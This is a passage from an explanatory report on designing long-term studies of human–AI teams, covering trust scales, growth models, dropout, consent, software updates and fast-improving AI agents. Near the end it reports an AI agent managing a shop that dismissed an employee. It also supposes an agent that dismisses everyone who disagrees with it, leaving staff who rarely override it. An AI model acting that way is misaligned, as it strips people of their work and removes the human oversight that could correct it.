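The students may have come to expect competence from the pilot and stopped checking, though the later failures may also have been harder. An evaluator can separate these explanations by preparing faults of equal difficulty and varying their order across teams. The cyber-attack result is harder to interpret because the attack came only once, near the end of the tenth and last mission, which also had the heaviest workload. Teams may have failed because the attack was hard to detect, because they were busy or because they were tired.

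The experiments were also short. In the first two, each team flew five 40-minute missions, three hours and 20 minutes in total. In the third, each team flew ten missions, six hours and 40 minutes in total, over two sessions one or two weeks apart. The teams had enough time to learn the task, but the results provide little evidence about a crew that has worked with the same autonomous pilot for two years.

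Much longer records are unusual. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023 to examine how trust forms, lasts or diminishes. It is a case study of a single aircraft programme, so it can suggest how trust develops over years but not how often other teams would follow the same course.

Demir and colleagues also measured how regular each team's communication was. For each minute of a mission, they noted which of the three team members had sent a message, then calculated how often sequences repeated. This measure, called determinism, ranges from 0 per cent for a pattern that never repeats to 100 per cent for one that repeats perfectly. In the second experiment, communication tended to be rigid in teams with a real software agent as pilot and unstable in teams with an untrained human pilot.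 The best teams had a trained experimenter as pilot, and their communication fell between the two, with a determinism of 47 per cent in one example.

Making 47 per cent a target would be a mistake. In the first experiment, the example of less predictable communication was a team with 46 per cent. Some of the high determinism in the software agent's teams came from periods when nobody sent a message. The measure is most useful for comparing the same team across waves, and someone still has to read a sample of the messages.

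A hospital should plant faults only in simulated prescriptions, with a clinician present who can stop the exercise. Staff can agree in advance to unannounced exercises within a given month, so that they aren't deceived about the study but can't prepare for a particular day. Testing each team with only one fault gives a very imprecise estimate. If 12 of 20 teams recover, the success rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Five faults in each exercise would give a better estimate, though not as good as 100 independent tests, because results from the same team tend to be similar. Some exercises should contain no faults, so that nurses don't learn to expect them.

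### When the same trust score means something different

Suppose a nurse rates trust in the dosing system at five out of seven in January and again in December. In January the nurse is comparing it with older software that crashed every week. By December the nurse has tried a better system at another hospital and expects more. The score may have stayed the same because the system improved and the nurse's standard rose by the same amount.

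Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes one possible cause, recalibration, in which a person's internal standard changes. Unlike an engineer calibrating a thermometer, people rating their own attitudes have no external standard to check against. People can also change how much importance they give particular questions, or what they understand the concept to mean. "Trust" might at first mean that the dosing system won't crash, and later that it will warn the nurse when its output is uncertain.

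*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* illustrates how to test for these changes. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a hidden level of well-being produces a person's answers, and then added restrictions one at a time. Applied to trust, the procedure has three steps:

1. Check that the same questions belong together at both waves. If they don't, the concept has changed.
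2. Require each question to be equally closely related to trust at both waves. If the model then fits worse, some questions have gained or lost importance.
3. Require the same level of trust to produce the same answer at both waves. If the fit worsens at this point, people are using the response scale differently.

If all three hold, a difference in average scores can count as a difference in trust. If some questions fail, the evaluator may still be able to let those questions vary and account for the shift when estimating the change in trust. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* describes this method.

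Such models usually need a few hundred respondents, and 20 teams of three nurses provide only 60. A smaller study can ask nurses at every wave to rate the same written description of an imaginary system. If their rating falls from five to four, their standard has probably become stricter, since the description hasn't changed. Asking a few nurses to explain their scores also helps.

The most widely used trust questionnaire has a more obvious problem, which is that one of its 12 items is "I am familiar with the system". People become more familiar with almost anything they use for a year. A rise from two to seven on that item alone would raise the average of all 12 by 0.42 points. If a hospital saw average trust rise from 5.1 to 5.4, greater familiarity could therefore explain the whole increase.

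In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the 12-item scale and a three-item version that leaves out familiarity. The three items measure whether the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. Participants read about an AI assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan, then rated the assistant on one of the two scales.

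| | Bad recommendation | Good recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 12-item scale | 3.45 | 5.05 |
| Three-item scale | 2.66 | 5.22 |

The short form separated the two assistants at least as well as the long one, so it is a sensible choice for monthly use. However, each participant read only one description, and the assistants differed greatly, so the experiment shows that the scale can distinguish a good system from a bad one, but not that it can detect a gradual change in one person's trust over several months. The short form also contains no question about integrity. Although it detected a difference when McGrath and colleagues varied whether sponsors had influenced the assistant's advice, a hospital worried about bias should keep some of the longer scale's questions.

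Evidence from people using a system is less encouraging. Ranes and colleagues had 17 Army aviators manage four computer tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could switch on automation for any of the tasks, and filled in the 12-item questionnaire after every trial. Their scores did not predict how long they used the automation, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted prompts to do so. Use also did not depend on whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

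With 17 people and about 20 minutes of work each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship, and the aviators had little time to notice how reliable the automation was. But *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports another experiment with the simulated aircraft in which trust was related to team performance. It is safest to treat questionnaires as evidence of what people think and logs as evidence of what they do.

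*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines whether trust scales are sensitive enough for human-autonomy teams. Existing surveys come from research on human teams or on automation, and may miss what is distinctive about a mixed team. A *Corrigendum* (2025) followed within weeks, so anyone who relies on the paper should read both.

Different scales can also show different trends within one study. In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing*, Bodala, Churamani and Gunes (2020) describe five weekly sessions that a human coach led through a remotely controlled robot. Participants' ratings of the robot's movement and conversation rose over the weeks, while their ratings of its likeability and intelligence showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire used to rate likeability and intelligence may not suit long-term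 studies. However, it may have been accurate, since the robot was the same each week. Nine participants are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### A straight line for each team

Once the scores are in, the simplest useful analysis fits a straight line to each team's results. Bodala and colleagues explain why this is better than comparing the group's average from wave to wave, which ignores how differently individuals change. The linear growth model is:

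score(i, t) = A + B·t + a(i) + b(i)·t + e(i, t)

Here A is the average score at the start, B is the average change per month, and t is the time in months. Team i starts a(i) points above or below the average, and its monthly change differs from B by b(i). The error, e(i, t), covers everything else that affects a score on the day, such as a tired team or an unusually hard test. If the average team starts at 80 and loses one point a month, A is 80 and B is −1. A team that starts at 85 and loses half a point a month has an a(i) of 5 and a b(i) of 0.5.

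*Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* adds a term for the difference between the two groups' slopes when a study has a control group. In all these models, the unit of analysis should be whatever the evaluator sampled. Three nurses in one team influence one another, so treating them as three separate teams would make the results look more precise than they are.

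Researchers can also use the model to work out how much they can learn from a given set of waves. Suppose 20 teams take a test of error detection three times. The error in each score has a standard deviation of 6 points, and teams' true slopes have a standard deviation of 1 point per month. With three equally spaced waves, the best-fitting slope for a team is its last score minus its first, divided by the number of months between them. Each score has an error variance of 6² = 36, so the difference between two scores has an error variance of 72. The slope's error variance is therefore 72 divided by the square of the number of months.

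| Step | Waves at months 0, 1 and 2 | Waves at months 0, 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one team's slope | 72 / 2² = 18 | 72 / 12² = 0.5 |
| Add the variance of true slopes (1² = 1) | 19 | 1.5 |
| Divide by 20 teams | 0.95 | 0.075 |
| Take the square root (standard error) | 0.97 | 0.27 |

Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give the general version of this calculation, which works for any number and spacing of waves:

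variance of average slope = [σ²(slope) + σ²(error) / Σ(t − t̄)²] / N

N is the number of teams and t̄ is the average time of the waves. If the waves are at months 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances from t̄ add up to 2. If they are at months 0, 6 and 12, the total is 72, so the errors matter much less.

If error detection really fell by one point a month, the two-month study would have less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant decline, compared with more than nine in ten for the 12-month study. The two-month study would need about 250 teams to match the precision of the 12-month study.

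Adding waves to the 12-month study would improve precision little. Five waves, three months apart, would reduce the standard error only from 0.27 to 0.26, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between teams. Doubling the number of teams would reduce it to 0.19. With 20 further teams as controls, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' slopes would be 0.39.

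The spacing matters even more for identifying which teams are declining fastest. *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance* (Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues, 2018) discusses an index of how far differences in estimated slopes reflect true differences. For the 12-month study it is 1 / 1.5, or 67 per cent. For the two-month study it is 1 / 19, or about 5 per cent, so a ranking of its teams would be almost entirely noise.

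All these figures depend on two standard deviations that the evaluator has to guess or take from a pilot study. Zhao and Edland recommend trying a range of plausible values. The standard error for the 12-month study would rise to 0.33 if the error had a standard deviation of 9 instead of 6, or to 0.47 if the slopes had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The calculation also assumes that errors at different waves are unrelated, which is doubtful when the waves are close together. A team that is short-staffed one month may still be short-staffed the next.

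### When a straight line is wrong

Many changes in these teams do not follow a straight line. People learn quickly at first and then level off, a failure can cut trust overnight, and a test score can't rise above 100. Suppose a team's score rises from 60 to 72 in the first three months and then stays there. Waves at months 0, 6 and 12 would give scores of 60, 72 and 72, and the best-fitting line would rise by one point a month. That line would predict a score of 80 at month 18, when the team would still be at 72.

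The middle wave can reveal such a problem. Its score does not affect the slope when the waves are equally spaced, but it should lie halfway between the first and last scores if the change is steady. In the example it is six points above halfway. With 20 teams and the same error as before, an average gap of about 3.2 points or more would be statistically significant, so a six-point gap would probably be detected if the other teams followed the same course. A smaller gap could easily be missed.

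Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate a separate average for each wave and assume nothing about the shape in between. This is the safest choice with three waves, though it can't predict what happens next. With more waves, the evaluator can fit two lines that meet at a chosen date, such as the end of training, or use a curve that flattens with practice. The data should also include the dates of software updates, because an update can cause a jump that a single line would spread over the year.

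Evaluators should choose the shape of the curve before they see the results. An evaluator who tries six curves and keeps the one with the steepest decline will find deskilling even in data that contain only noise.

### Teams that leave the study

If 5 per cent of the remaining teams leave each month, a study that begins with 40 teams will have about 22 after a year (40 × 0.95¹² = 21.6). Recruiting more teams at the start can offset this loss, but it doesn't help if the teams that leave differ from those that stay.

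Suppose 20 of the 40 teams score 50 at the first wave and the other 20 score 70, for an average of 60. All the low-scoring teams then leave. The remaining teams still score 70 at the next wave, so the average has risen by ten points although no team has improved. Anyone who compared the two averages would wrongly credit the system with a large benefit.

A growth model avoids this mistake because it compares each team with its own starting point. The teams that stayed began and ended at 70, so the estimated slope is zero. This is correct if the data are "missing at random", which means that a team's departure does not depend on its uncollected scores once the analysis has accounted for the scores and other facts on record. The term does not mean that teams leave by chance.

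The assumption can hold if the weaker teams left because they had started with low scores, but it fails if they left because the system was making their work worse after the first wave. Suppose their scores would have fallen from 50 to 40. The true average at the second wave would be 55, a fall of five points, but the model would still estimate no change. Analysts couldn't detect the error from the recorded scores, because these would be the same in both cases.

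| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse only teams that stay | Compares the same teams at every wave | Teams that left would have changed in the same way |
| Growth model using all the data | Includes the scores that teams gave before leaving | Data are missing at random, and the line has the right shape |
| Multiple imputation | Fills each gap several times with plausible scores and combines the results | Usually the same, but it can also use facts such as staffing levels |
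| Weighting | Counts remaining teams more heavily if they resemble those that left | The evaluator has measured the reasons for leaving, and some teams of each kind remain |
| Follow-up of teams that left | Obtains one last score from as many as possible | Teams that agree resemble those that refuse |
| Sensitivity analysis | Repeats the analysis with different guesses about the missing scores | The guesses include something close to the truth |

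Weighting would fail in the example because every low-scoring team left, so no similar team remains to represent them. A sensitivity analysis would be more useful. Half the teams are missing, so each one-point fall in their average score lowers the true average for all teams by half a point. If the hospital would withdraw the system after an average fall of five points, the missing teams' scores would need to have fallen by an average of ten to reach that threshold. Managers who know those teams can judge whether that is likely.

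Following up with teams that drop out usually deserves the most effort, because it replaces an assumption about them with data. These teams may accept only a five-minute version of the test and one question about why they stopped. The evaluator should also record whether a team closed, changed managers or disliked the system, because these reasons imply different things about the missing scores.

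Published studies often simply state the assumption that data are missing at random. Bodala and colleagues assumed this about missed sessions. Four of the nine people in the robot group missed a session, compared with one of the nine who met the human coach in person. The difference could easily be chance, but people who were tired of the robot may have been more likely to stay away.

### Recording people at work for months

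In most studies in this field, researchers ask for consent once, before a session of an hour or two. Ranes and colleagues followed US rules on human research, obtained review board approval and collected written consent from every aviator. Participation took at most two hours. Bodala and colleagues obtained consent for audio and video recording, and sent the data between the robot and the coach over an encrypted network.

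These are good practices, but an employer who records staff for a year needs to do more. Over that time, people forget that a microphone is running, new staff join, and patients who haven't signed a consent form enter the room. Staff may also feel unable to refuse a request from their employer. The law on recording workers and patients differs between countries, so the evaluator needs local legal advice as well as ethical approval.

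Consent works better if the evaluator asks for it again at each wave, tells people what the recordings have captured so far and lets them stop without giving a reason. The person asking should not be their manager. People should also be able to refuse one kind of measurement and stay in the study. For example, a nurse could refuse audio recording but still take the tests. This reduces dropout, because some people will leave if they have to accept everything to take part.

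The greatest risk to staff is that managers will use the data for another purpose. A log that shows which nurse overrides the system could help to improve the software, but it could also be used in a disciplinary hearing. If nurses suspect that it will be used to discipline them, they will change what they do and the data will lose much of their value. A written agreement should keep individual records away from managers and state the exceptions, such as an immediate danger to a patient.

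Removing names gives limited protection in small groups. If a ward has one male night nurse, a table of results by sex and shift identifies him. Reports should combine results from several teams, and the file that links names to codes should stay with the researchers.

The best way to protect the nurses is to collect less data about them. Demir and colleagues needed only the sender and time of each message to measure the rhythm of communication, so a hospital could do the same without storing the content. Finding out whether nurses volunteer warnings or wait to be asked does require knowing what they said. For that, researchers can code a week of recordings, have a colleague check a sample, and delete the audio on a date that the nurses agreed to at the start.

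## What to do when the system or the staff change during the study

The machine and the people in a team seldom stay the same over a year, which makes it harder to compare the team with its earlier self. Between the first test and the second, the manufacturer may release new software or a nurse may leave. Such changes can affect a study even when each person takes part only briefly. In the trials of Volvo's Pilot Assist mentioned earlier, each driver took part for only four weeks, but the researchers needed two and a half years to collect the data. In that time the car's software, the training and the kind of driver they recruited all changed.

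### A first result from ten drivers

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. They treated drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

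The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the video, and recoded all of it. IIHS then raised the figures to more than three times and 17 times, and described both as comparisons with the start of the study, which appears to be wrong for the second figure. *Rinse and repeat*, a later manuscript by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), gives the full results. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

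Both corrected figures are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the threefold rise runs from 0.96 to 11.2, so there may have been no rise, and the interval for the 17-fold difference runs from 3.4 to 88. The ten drivers together provided only 1.6 hours of usable motorway driving with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two. They had both hands off the wheel for about 30 seconds (0.5 per cent) of the first period and about four minutes (6.2 per cent) of the second. A change this large deserved a follow-up, but one or two unusual drivers could have produced it.

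### Checking whether the samples overlap

*Rinse and repeat* is the manuscript of the three-group analysis that Reagan and colleagues published in 2025. Of its 29 drivers, only the 19 in groups B and C are new. Group A consists of the ten drivers from the first study, with their video recoded, so the full sample is not an independent replication of that study.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
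| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Period | Nov 2016 – June 2017 | June 2017 – March 2018 | July 2018 – May 2019 |
| Software | Original | After the first update | After both updates |
| Recruitment | Commuters with at least 30 minutes of highway each way, five days a week | Same as group A | Commuters with at least 100 highway miles a week |
| Training | Emphasised what the system can't do | Same as group A | Emphasised its benefits, with a demonstration by a researcher |
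| Hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in group B, but this does not confirm the first result, because the measure had changed. The new analysis also counted eating, grooming and reaching for objects, which the first study had not treated as disengagement. In group B, these activities rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent of the time. By the first study's definition, group B became less disengaged, since use of electronics fell from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent and drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel.

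Group B's results therefore support the broad claim that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system, but they don't replicate the specific behaviours. The evidence is also thin, because the rise comes from about nine minutes of distraction in 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist.

### Why the software can't explain the third group

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The software updates do not clearly explain this. The first update kept the steering assistance active in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and sharp curves, which could well make drivers look away sooner. The second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent, with red icons and repeated tones, which should have had the opposite effect.

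But group C also drove more on highways and heard more about the benefits of Pilot Assist before starting. Any of these differences could have produced the result. Ian Reagan, who led the research, told IIHS that the team "couldn't say for sure" that differences between the groups came from the software.

Comparing each group with its own manual driving rules out the explanation that group C simply contained more distractible people. In manual driving, group C was distracted 15 per cent of the time in the first two weeks, only slightly more than the 12 to 13 per cent in the other groups. But the comparison can't show whether software, training or practice led these drivers to behave so differently with Pilot Assist on.

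Practice is a strong candidate. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours, compared with about ten minutes in group A. Over the whole month, the average driver in group A used it for 16 minutes, which a driver in group C would have reached in about two days. If people adapt according to how much they use a system, group C may have gone through the same change as the others within the first two weeks. In their published abstract, Reagan and colleagues likewise suggest that high exposure to highways may have made the distraction appear sooner. Plotting distraction against minutes of use, instead of weeks, would be a simple way to check.

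### Freeze, record or run side by side

An evaluator who expects updates has three choices.

| Choice | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Learning how people change while the machine stays the same | The results may describe a version that nobody still uses |
| Let it change and record every version | Judging the system as staff experience it | Software, season and experience change together |
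| Run old and new versions side by side | Measuring what an update does | More teams, and two versions to support |

Freezing the system makes the results simplest to analyse and works well for a study of a few weeks, but it requires an agreement with whoever controls the updates. The Volvo updates took place during routine servicing, and the researchers hadn't asked for them. An evaluator shouldn't withhold a fix for a dangerous fault, so even a frozen study needs a rule for exceptions. If the software runs on the supplier's computers, the contract has to require the supplier to keep the old version available until the last wave of data collection.

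If the system will change during the study, the evaluator needs a detailed record of what each update changes, not just a version number. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the first Volvo update but gave few details of what it changed. A researcher who knew the cars then drove about 60 miles on roads where Pilot Assist used to switch itself off, and found that it now stayed on almost continuously. Volvo representatives didn't tell the researchers until November 2023, more than six years after that update, that the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centring cut out. This matters because drivers who can steer without switching the system off have more reason to keep a hand on the wheel.

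For the drug-dosing system, the record should give the date each ward received each version, any changes to settings or training, and the doses each version proposed for the same 500 test prescriptions. Comparing these doses would show where they had changed, even if the supplier described the changes only as "improvements" in its notes.

Of the three choices, only a side-by-side comparison measures the effect of an update directly. The Volvo researchers had two cars, so they could in principle have left the old software on one and assigned drivers to the cars at random. With so few drivers the estimate would have been rough, but it would have separated the effect of the software from that of the recruitment policy.

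Three groups are better than two. Suppose a hospital assigns some wards to the old version of a dosing system, some to the new version from the start, and some to the old version for three months and then the new one. The table gives the share of wrong doses that each group catches.

| | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| New version throughout | 90% | 90% | 90% |
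| Old version, new from month 4 | 84% | 80% | 89% |

The new version is six points better for people who learned on it. In month 4, however, the wards that switched to it catch 80 per cent, ten points less than wards that had it from the start. By month 6 the gap is one point. A hospital that compared its own results in months 3 and 4 would see a four-point fall and might reject a better system. If it tested the new version only on newly trained staff, it would miss the dangerous drop in the month after the switch.

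If wards' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, such a study needs about 28 wards in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point difference. Adjusting for each ward's starting score would reduce that number, but a single hospital would probably still need partner hospitals.

### How a better machine can make a worse team

People learn where a machine tends to fail, and they check those cases most carefully. If an update changes where the machine fails, people may keep checking the wrong cases, which explains the dip after an update.

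Suppose nurses know the dosing system is unreliable for children, so they check children's doses closely and catch 90 per cent of the errors. They catch only 20 per cent of the errors in doses for patients with kidney disease. An update then removes most of the errors in children's doses but adds a few in doses for kidney patients.

| Per 1,000 doses | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
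|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors for children | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| System's errors for kidney patients | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed errors for children | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed errors for kidney patients | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Total missed | 12 | 17 | 3 |

After the update, the system makes 40 per cent fewer errors, but at first 42 per cent more errors get past the nurses. Once the nurses learn to check kidney patients as carefully as they check children, only three errors get past them. The supplier can therefore truthfully call the update an improvement, even though the hospital sees more harm in the first month.

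Evaluators can measure this risk in advance by calculating the update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, the old version got 950 doses right. If all 20 of the new errors for kidney patients fall among those doses, and the old version also made all the errors for children, compatibility is 930 out of 950, or 98 per cent. This high figure does not mean the update is safe, because the other 2 per cent are doses that nurses hardly check. Evaluators should look at where the new errors occur, as well as how many there are, and tell staff what they find before the update is in use.

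The Volvo trials can't test this explanation, because each driver used only one version. No driver learned to expect the steering to drop out in a tunnel and then switched to a version in which it usually didn't. The evaluator of a similar trial could keep a few drivers in the study through the update and film them in the weeks before and after it.

### Rules for planned changes to medical AI

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide which updates need a new review. US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under FDA guidance first finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application,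 as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still generally needs a new application.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the provider specified a change in advance and the first assessment covered it, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

These rules help an evaluator by requiring the manufacturer to list likely changes in advance. A hospital could ask for that list when it signs the contract and schedule its waves around the expected releases. However, the approved tests may focus on the software's performance. The update in the example would easily pass a test of overall accuracy, so the hospital would also need to see results for each patient group and check what its own nurses do.

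A study can have a change plan of its own. For the dosing system, the plan might let the supplier correct spelling or speed up the screen at any time. Any change to the proposed doses would first have to be tested on the 500 test prescriptions and in an exercise with ten nurses. If the system made new errors for any group of patients, the evaluator would add a wave of measurement in the week after the release. A change that let the system give doses without a nurse's approval would end the study, because it would change the nurse's job.

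### AI agents that change every few months

Medical software may change once or twice a year, but AI agents change much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, estimate that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Over a 12-month study this adds up to:

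2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

An evaluator can't treat the agent as roughly constant. If the agent can do one-hour tasks at the first wave, its successor may be able to do ten-hour tasks at the last. This doesn't make the team ten times as productive, because people still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

The pace is also hard to predict. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over its whole record, which would imply less than a fourfold change in a year. The horizon of a single version is even harder to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two versions of Claude Opus, released two and a half months apart, with estimated horizons of about five and 12 hours. The interval for the second runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contains few very long tasks.

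For a given set of tasks, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An evaluator can use the trend to plan how often to measure, but shouldn't use a published horizon as a measure of the particular agent in the study. That agent may not have a published horizon, since METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip some releases.

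As agents improve, tests also become too easy for them. When METR replaced its set of tasks in January, it published estimates from both the old and new sets. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from about 165 to about 131 days, so the new tasks made recent progress look faster. A workplace study can do the same by giving staff both the old and the new test at one wave. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a jump in scores came from the team or the test.

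### Repeated measurement at OpenAI

OpenAI repeatedly measures its own research staff and their agents while both change. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) tracks what researchers spend on agents, how they allocate their time and what they produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks agents completed without human help.

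| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Grouping tasks by difficulty matters because people give better agents harder work. Suppose agents start with 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and complete 80 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Their overall success rate is 74 per cent. Later they receive 50 of each, and complete 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 50 per cent of the hard ones. They have improved at both, but their overall rate has fallen to 70 per cent.

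Even within a group, the comparison depends on how OpenAI classified the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier round of measurement published in September, used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes become more common as agents take on more open-ended work, the remaining tasks may become less representative of the whole job. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

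Both rounds provide more information about the agents than about the people. The September report gives one hint of how the team had changed. Researchers were posting fewer requests in a main internal support channel, and one team had stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments. OpenAI interprets this as agents taking over the troubleshooting. That would save time, but researchers may also be losing practice at it, and only a test without the agents could show whether they are.

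New ways of working can make a measure obsolete too. METR (2026) found that developers now run several agents at once, which complicates any measure of the time spent on each task. If a developer starts four tasks, goes to lunch and checks all four afterwards, the time spent on each depends largely on how it is defined. Output per week, with a separate check of quality, is more likely to stay comparable throughout a long study.

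### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a rare case of an AI agent working with the same business for months. Andon Labs, an AI research start-up, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an agent in charge of its human staff. In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the agent, Anthropic's Claude, had dismissed an employee. The shop was still open in September, when a report reposted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said it had no customers and was losing money.

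This case lasted five months, longer than almost any laboratory experiment, but it was followed by journalists, who recorded the striking events. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, regards the shop mainly as marketing for the start-up. An evaluator would need to know which version of Claude managed the staff each week, how often people corrected it, and whether they became more or less willing to do so.

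The dismissal also complicates the analysis. Evaluators normally treat staff turnover as external to the study, but if the machine can dismiss people, turnover is one of its effects. An agent that dismissed everyone who disagreed with it would end up with a team that rarely overrode it, so following up the people who leave is even more important than usual.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* instead simulates the whole business. Each model runs an imaginary vending-machine company for a year, and the score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Every version faces the same year, so they are easy to compare. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 and GPT-5.6 Sol with about $9,600, a difference well beyond the stated margins. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were only about $250 apart, with margins of more than $1,000 each, so the results don't show which is better. The test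 can help in choosing a version for a workplace study, but it has no human teammates, so it can't predict how staff will get on with that version.

### When people leave and others join

Research on human teams suggests that changing the members affects more than the team's results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (Cooke, 2019) describes an experiment in which 39 teams of three each flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft for five 40-minute missions. People returned after either 3–5 or 10–13 weeks for three more missions. About half of the teams kept the same members, and the researchers regrouped the rest so that people had new partners.

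| | Break of 3–5 weeks | Break of 10–13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same members | No loss of performance | Performance fell |
| Mixed members | Performance fell | Performance fell |

Staying together protected a team's performance over a short break but not over a long one. Ratings of how well the members worked together improved after the break in the mixed teams but not in the teams that had stayed together, which the researchers had not expected. Tests of the members' knowledge showed no change. The mixed teams' ratings may have improved because people who don't know each other have to state things that old partners take for granted. An evaluator who measured only performance would have seen only the disadvantage of mixing teams.

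The experiment had only about ten teams in each condition, and three missions are too few to show whether the mixed teams would have caught up. Unlike the experiment, workplaces seldom replace everyone's partners at once. When one nurse out of three leaves, the other two can explain how things work.

Some of this probably also applies to teams with machines. A newcomer may know the manual but not that the dosing system performs poorly for kidney patients, and may learn this only if colleagues mention it. Newcomers also haven't had the experiences that shaped their colleagues' trust. In Cooke's account of the later experiment with planted faults, trust in the supposed software pilot fell over time in teams at every level of performance. Someone who joined for the eighth mission would not have seen the earlier failures, and might trust the pilot as much as the others had at the start.

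It is less certain that a new software version affects a team the way a new human partner does. An update reaches every team on the same day, and staff may not notice it, in which case they have no reason to start explaining themselves more clearly. A simple test would be to announce an update prominently to a randomly chosen half of the wards and see whether their nurses check more doses in the following weeks than nurses on the other wards.

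Turnover can also change a ward's average when no individual has changed. Suppose a ward has ten nurses, and the four who leave caught 90 per cent of wrong doses while the six who stay catch 80 per cent. The ward's average was 84 per cent. If the replacements catch 75 per cent, it falls to 78. The hospital should know about this fall because it matters to patients, but it isn't evidence of deskilling. The evaluator should report results for the whole ward and, separately, for the nurses who were there throughout.

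New staff also help evaluators separate the effects of experience from those of the software version. If every nurse starts on the same day, the two advance together. But in month 8, a nurse who joined in month 7 will be using the same version on the same ward as colleagues with eight months' experience. If the hospital is still hiring similar people, the difference between them reflects experience. Evaluators should therefore enrol newcomers when they arrive and record their start dates.

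### What can outlast a version

A common objection to long studies is that they are obsolete by the time they appear, which is true of their findings about any particular version of a system. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers by 19 per cent applied to the tools of early 2025, and within a year METR thought that newer tools were probably speeding them up.

But short studies go out of date too. If AI agents keep improving at the rate that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, a one-day experiment that takes a year to publish will describe agents with a tenth of the current time horizon. A year-long study with the same publication delay will describe agents with about a hundredth of it. Both are too late to help anyone choose a version, so the better remedy is to publish after each wave. OpenAI's two reports came out about ten weeks apart.

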